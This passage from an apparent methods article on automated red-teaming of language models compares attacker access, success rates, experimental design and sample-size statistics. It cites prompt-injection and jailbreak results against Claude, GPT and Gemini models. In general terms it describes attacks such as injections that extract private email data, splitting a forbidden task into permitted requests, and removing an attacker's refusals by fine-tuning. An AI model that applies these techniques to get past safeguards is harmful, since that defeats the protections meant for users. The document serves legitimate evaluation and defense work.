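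Giving the attacker more access than an outsider would have matters much less in a search for worst cases. A tester may need token probabilities to find an injection, but the injection itself can be ordinary text that anyone could send. However, a test with extra access can't show how likely an outsider is to find it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 treats discoverability as one of four separate measures of a jailbreak's severity, along with how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on and how much effort it takes to use.

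### Comparing models fairly

Equal access doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. Gray Swan, a security company, ran two versions of its Shade attacker on Claude models in coding environments. Both versions had trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, and both made 200 attempts per scenario. The newer version had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded with the models' reasoning on and no extra safeguards against prompt injection:

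| Target | Older attacker | Newer attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Opus 5 looks much more robust than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker and much less robust against the newer one. A comparison of models should therefore include more than one attacker.

The target has to stay the same too, but in the newer test a classifier for cybersecurity risks redirected about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded on almost nine in ten of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests.

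Users of Fable 5.1 get this mixture of models, so the combined rate of 56.9% is the right one for estimating their risk. It is a poor measure of how robust Fable 5.1 is by itself.

### Access for training data

An attacker that produces training data needs to find many different weaknesses. In preliminary experiments at OpenAI, attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders, each robust to different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to look for each one's particular weaknesses. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen models and replayed each successful attack on the other eight, the attacks didn't always work. Seeing how its targets behave can therefore help an attacker find more varied attacks, provided that the targets differ.

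The attacks also have to be valid. For jailbreaks, OpenAI rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. A model trained to resist such prompts would learn little about withholding harmful information that the user doesn't already have.

### Does extra access overstate the risk?

Anthropic calls the threat model in its coding and computer-use tests "deliberately permissive". The attacker optimises directly against the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and are more likely to be detected if they try repeatedly. OpenAI similarly says that one of its tests of GPT‑5.6 inflates success rates because it leaves out protections outside the model.

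Failure rates can differ greatly between tests. On a benchmark of injections that people wrote against other models in public competitions, Fable 5.1's failure rate in coding scenarios was 0.3% after 15 attempts. The newer Shade attacker succeeded on 56.9% of single attempts. The two tests differ in scenarios and attacker skill as well as access, so neither figure can be used to correct the other.

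One argument for giving the attacker extra access is that it makes up for limited test time. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Real attackers can keep trying for months, and there are many more of them than testers.

This reply is reasonable, but nothing ensures that the two errors cancel. If an attempt succeeds with probability q with the extra access and p without it, then T attempts with access are as likely to find a failure as M ordinary attempts when

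$$(1-q)^T=(1-p)^M,$$

which for small probabilities means that M is about qT/p. Suppose that access raises the chance from 0.1% to 1%. Then 200 attempts with access are worth about 2,000 without. That is too few to represent everyone who might attack a popular chatbot, but too many if the provider bans an account after ten suspicious messages. And if an attack depends on a secret that outsiders can't obtain, p is zero and no amount of patience will replace the access.

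A tester can estimate the ratio q/p by running the same attacker with and without the extra access on some scenarios. Reporting both results is better than assuming one bias offsets the other.

The number of attempts an attacker gets can matter as much as its access. In Anthropic's computer-use test, Shade succeeded on two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, or 0.07%. The two successes came in different scenarios, so Shade succeeded in two of the 14 scenarios, or 14%. The 0.07% figure is closer to the risk from an attacker who gets one attempt, while 14% is closer to the risk from an attacker who can make 200 attempts unnoticed.

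### What developers disclose

Google's 2025 tests of Gemini 2.5 used prompt injections to try to extract private information from an email assistant. Two of the attacks could read the target's probability of falling for the injection, while Google's version of TAP saw only the target's text. These are the success rates of the best injection from each method on 500 new scenarios:

| Attack | What guides it | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
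|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | Probability of success | 40.8% | 61.4% |
| Beam search | Probability of success | 4.2% | 63.8% |
| TAP | Text alone | 53.6% | 30.8% |

TAP had the least access but did best against Flash, so a tester can't assume that the attack with the most access will find the most failures. The three methods search in very different ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much the probabilities add.

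The more recent disclosures give some of the attacker's feedback and budget:

| Test | What the attacker gets | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT‑Red's training and search tool | The target's run, token probabilities and judges' feedback, depending on the scenario | A limited number of queries |
| OpenAI, ten data-theft scenarios | Lessons from earlier attempts, including on other scenarios, and a choice of which to try next | Results plotted against tokens used |
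| Anthropic, cyber misuse | Access to the target, notice of blocks and the option to backtrack | 400 calls |
| Anthropic, coding injections | Earlier training on the test scenarios against older Claude models | 200 attempts per scenario |
| Anthropic, browser injections | Attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 attempts per scenario |

These descriptions are useful but incomplete. Anthropic's description of the coding test, for example, explains how Shade trained but not what it reads after each of its 200 attempts. None of the tests measures what each channel contributes.

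Testers also need to disclose what counts as a success. *GreyZone* (2026) points out that a red-teaming service may see only part of an agent's run, so its evaluation should specify both the criterion and the evidence. For example, Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks when it tested Fable 5.1. On review, one involved only finding and patching a flaw, which Anthropic allows. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into individually permitted requests. Four of those led to a working exploit, each time with help from a weaker model. The testers therefore had 11 successes if every candidate break counts, four if only working exploits count, and none if the exploit must be built with Fable 5.1 alone.

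### Testing one channel at a time

An experiment that measures what a channel contributes should use the same attacker, target version, query budget and held-out judge in every arm. The attacker may still refuse more often in some arms than in others, because its context differs between them. Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned their attackers on nearly 1,500 harmful examples to remove refusals before comparing them. The held-out judge should score every reply, as theirs did.

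The program also has to use the score the same way in every arm. If it stops attacks or chooses branches by score in one arm, it should do so in all of them, even where the attacker can't see the score. It is simpler to turn both functions off and let every attack use its full budget.

In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, one model diagnoses failures and another writes the next attack. In a setup like this, hiding the target's reply from the attack writer may have no effect if the diagnosis already summarises that reply, so an experiment that removes a channel should specify which model loses it.

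The reply and the score overlap, so removing them one at a time can make both look unimportant. A two-by-two design also removes them together. A placebo arm, like CoER's history from other tasks, adds feedback of the same length and format that belongs to a different attack. With invented results:

| Arm | Target's reply | Judge's score | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shown | Shown | 35% |
| B | Shown | Hidden | 32% |
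| C | Hidden | Shown | 30% |
| D | Hidden | Hidden | 20% |
| E | From another task | From another task | 23% |

Starting from A, hiding the score costs 3 points and hiding the reply costs 5, but hiding both costs 15. The score is worth 3 points when the attacker can read the reply and 10 when it can't. The difference between those effects is the interaction:

$$(A-B)-(C-D)=3-10=-7.$$

A negative interaction means that the two channels partly replace each other.

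Judging by arm E, 3 of the 15 points seem to come from having any feedback and 12 from having the right feedback. The placebo isn't completely inert, because the attacker can still learn about the target from failures on other tasks. Adding an arm with feedback from a different target would help separate those general lessons from the effect of having more text in the context.

An attacker trained with a channel may do badly without it, as in CoER. OpenAI reduced this problem in its comparison of sequential and independent queries by using a frozen, prompted model as the attacker instead of the trained GPT‑Red, so neither arm had an advantage from training on OpenAI's sequential tool. If the attacker needs training, the tester should train a separate version for each arm and repeat the training with several random seeds, because extra test attempts can't show whether one training run happened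 to go well.

### Repeating each attack

A success may be a fluke, because many targets answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose an attacker writes 100 prompts, 90 with a 2% chance of success and ten with a 40% chance. If it tries each prompt once, about six will succeed, but about two of those successes will come from weak prompts that would almost never work again. About six of the ten strong prompts will fail and look useless.

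In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) sent each of 384 attacks to the target 50 times, always in a new conversation. The share of tries that succeeded estimates that attack's probability of success. Most attacks had estimated probabilities near zero, while a smaller group worked fairly often. The ordinary single-try success rate is the average of these probabilities, so it doesn't show the difference between the two groups.

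They then used the estimates to improve the attacker's instructions. A program found pairs of similarly worded attacks with very different success rates, and a language model revised the instructions based on the contrast. This raised the attacker's average success more than using pairs in which one attack had succeeded and the other had failed on a single try. It also required 50 times as many queries to the target, and the comparison doesn't show whether using those queries for more attacks would have worked as well.

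GPT‑4o served as attacker, target and judge, with random sampling in all three roles. An attack's estimated success rate is therefore affected by random variation in the judge's scores as well as in the target's replies. Scoring each saved reply several times would show how much of the variation comes from the judge.

Repeated trials also help sort attacks after a search. OpenAI measured the average success rate of each GPT‑Red attack over several trials, then trained GPT‑5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation.

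For estimating an attacker's overall success rate, more attacks are usually better than more repeats. With n attacks and m repeats of each, the equivalent number of independent attempts is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between attacks. If ρ is 0.3, the 19,200 trials by Freenor and colleagues are worth only about 1,200 independent attempts. Even unlimited repeats would raise this to just 1,280.

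Replaying a finished prompt doesn't test the value of feedback either, because the attacker has already written the prompt. To test that value, the tester has to repeat the whole attack from an empty history.

### How many attempts are enough

Each attempt here is a complete attack on one behaviour, including all its queries. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

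$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

attempts. For rates centred on 35%, this gives:

| True difference | Attempts per arm |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 3,960 |
| 5 points | 1,420 |
| 10 points | 350 |
| 20 points | 90 |

A test with 50 behaviours per arm, a common size in this field, would reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more. By the same calculation, CoER's test, with 1,187 cases per arm, would detect a real 3-point effect only about a third of the time, so its small, inconclusive losses are unsurprising.

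Freenor and colleagues chose 384 attacks because that is enough to estimate a single success rate to within 5 percentage points. It is far too few to detect a 5-point difference between two attackers, since 384 independent attempts with each attacker give only about a 31% chance of detecting it.

Running both arms on the same behaviours can reduce the number needed. If D is the share of behaviours whose outcome changes between arms, in either direction, and d is the true difference, the requirement is about

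$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{D}+0.84\sqrt{D-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}.$$

Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 630 behaviours if 20% of them change outcome, and about 310 if 10% do. A small pilot can estimate this percentage, D. The tester must also save the result for each behaviour, not just the totals.

The two-by-two design needs about 710 attempts in each of its four arms to detect an average effect of 5 points for either the reply or the score, which is roughly the same total as a single two-arm test. Detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 2,860 attempts per arm, because the calculation combines the random error of all four arms.

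Testing many channels also makes false alarms more likely. If a tester compares six ablations with the full attacker and none has any real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach about 26%. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by six keeps that chance below 5%, but raises the number of attempts needed to detect a 5-point difference to about 2,200 per arm.

### Reporting strength, diversity and coverage together

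For each arm, the tester should report the attack success rate with its margin of error, the number of different strategies in a sample with the same number of successes from each arm, and the share of a fixed list of weaknesses that the attacks reached. Replaying the successful attacks would show how many were flukes.

The best access may depend on the purpose. Suppose that hiding the score from the attacker lowers ASR from 35% to 32% but raises the number of different strategies among 100 successes from 8 to 15. A team collecting training data would probably hide the score. A team looking for any way to make the target take one particular dangerous action might show it, or split its budget between an attacker that sees the score and one that doesn't.
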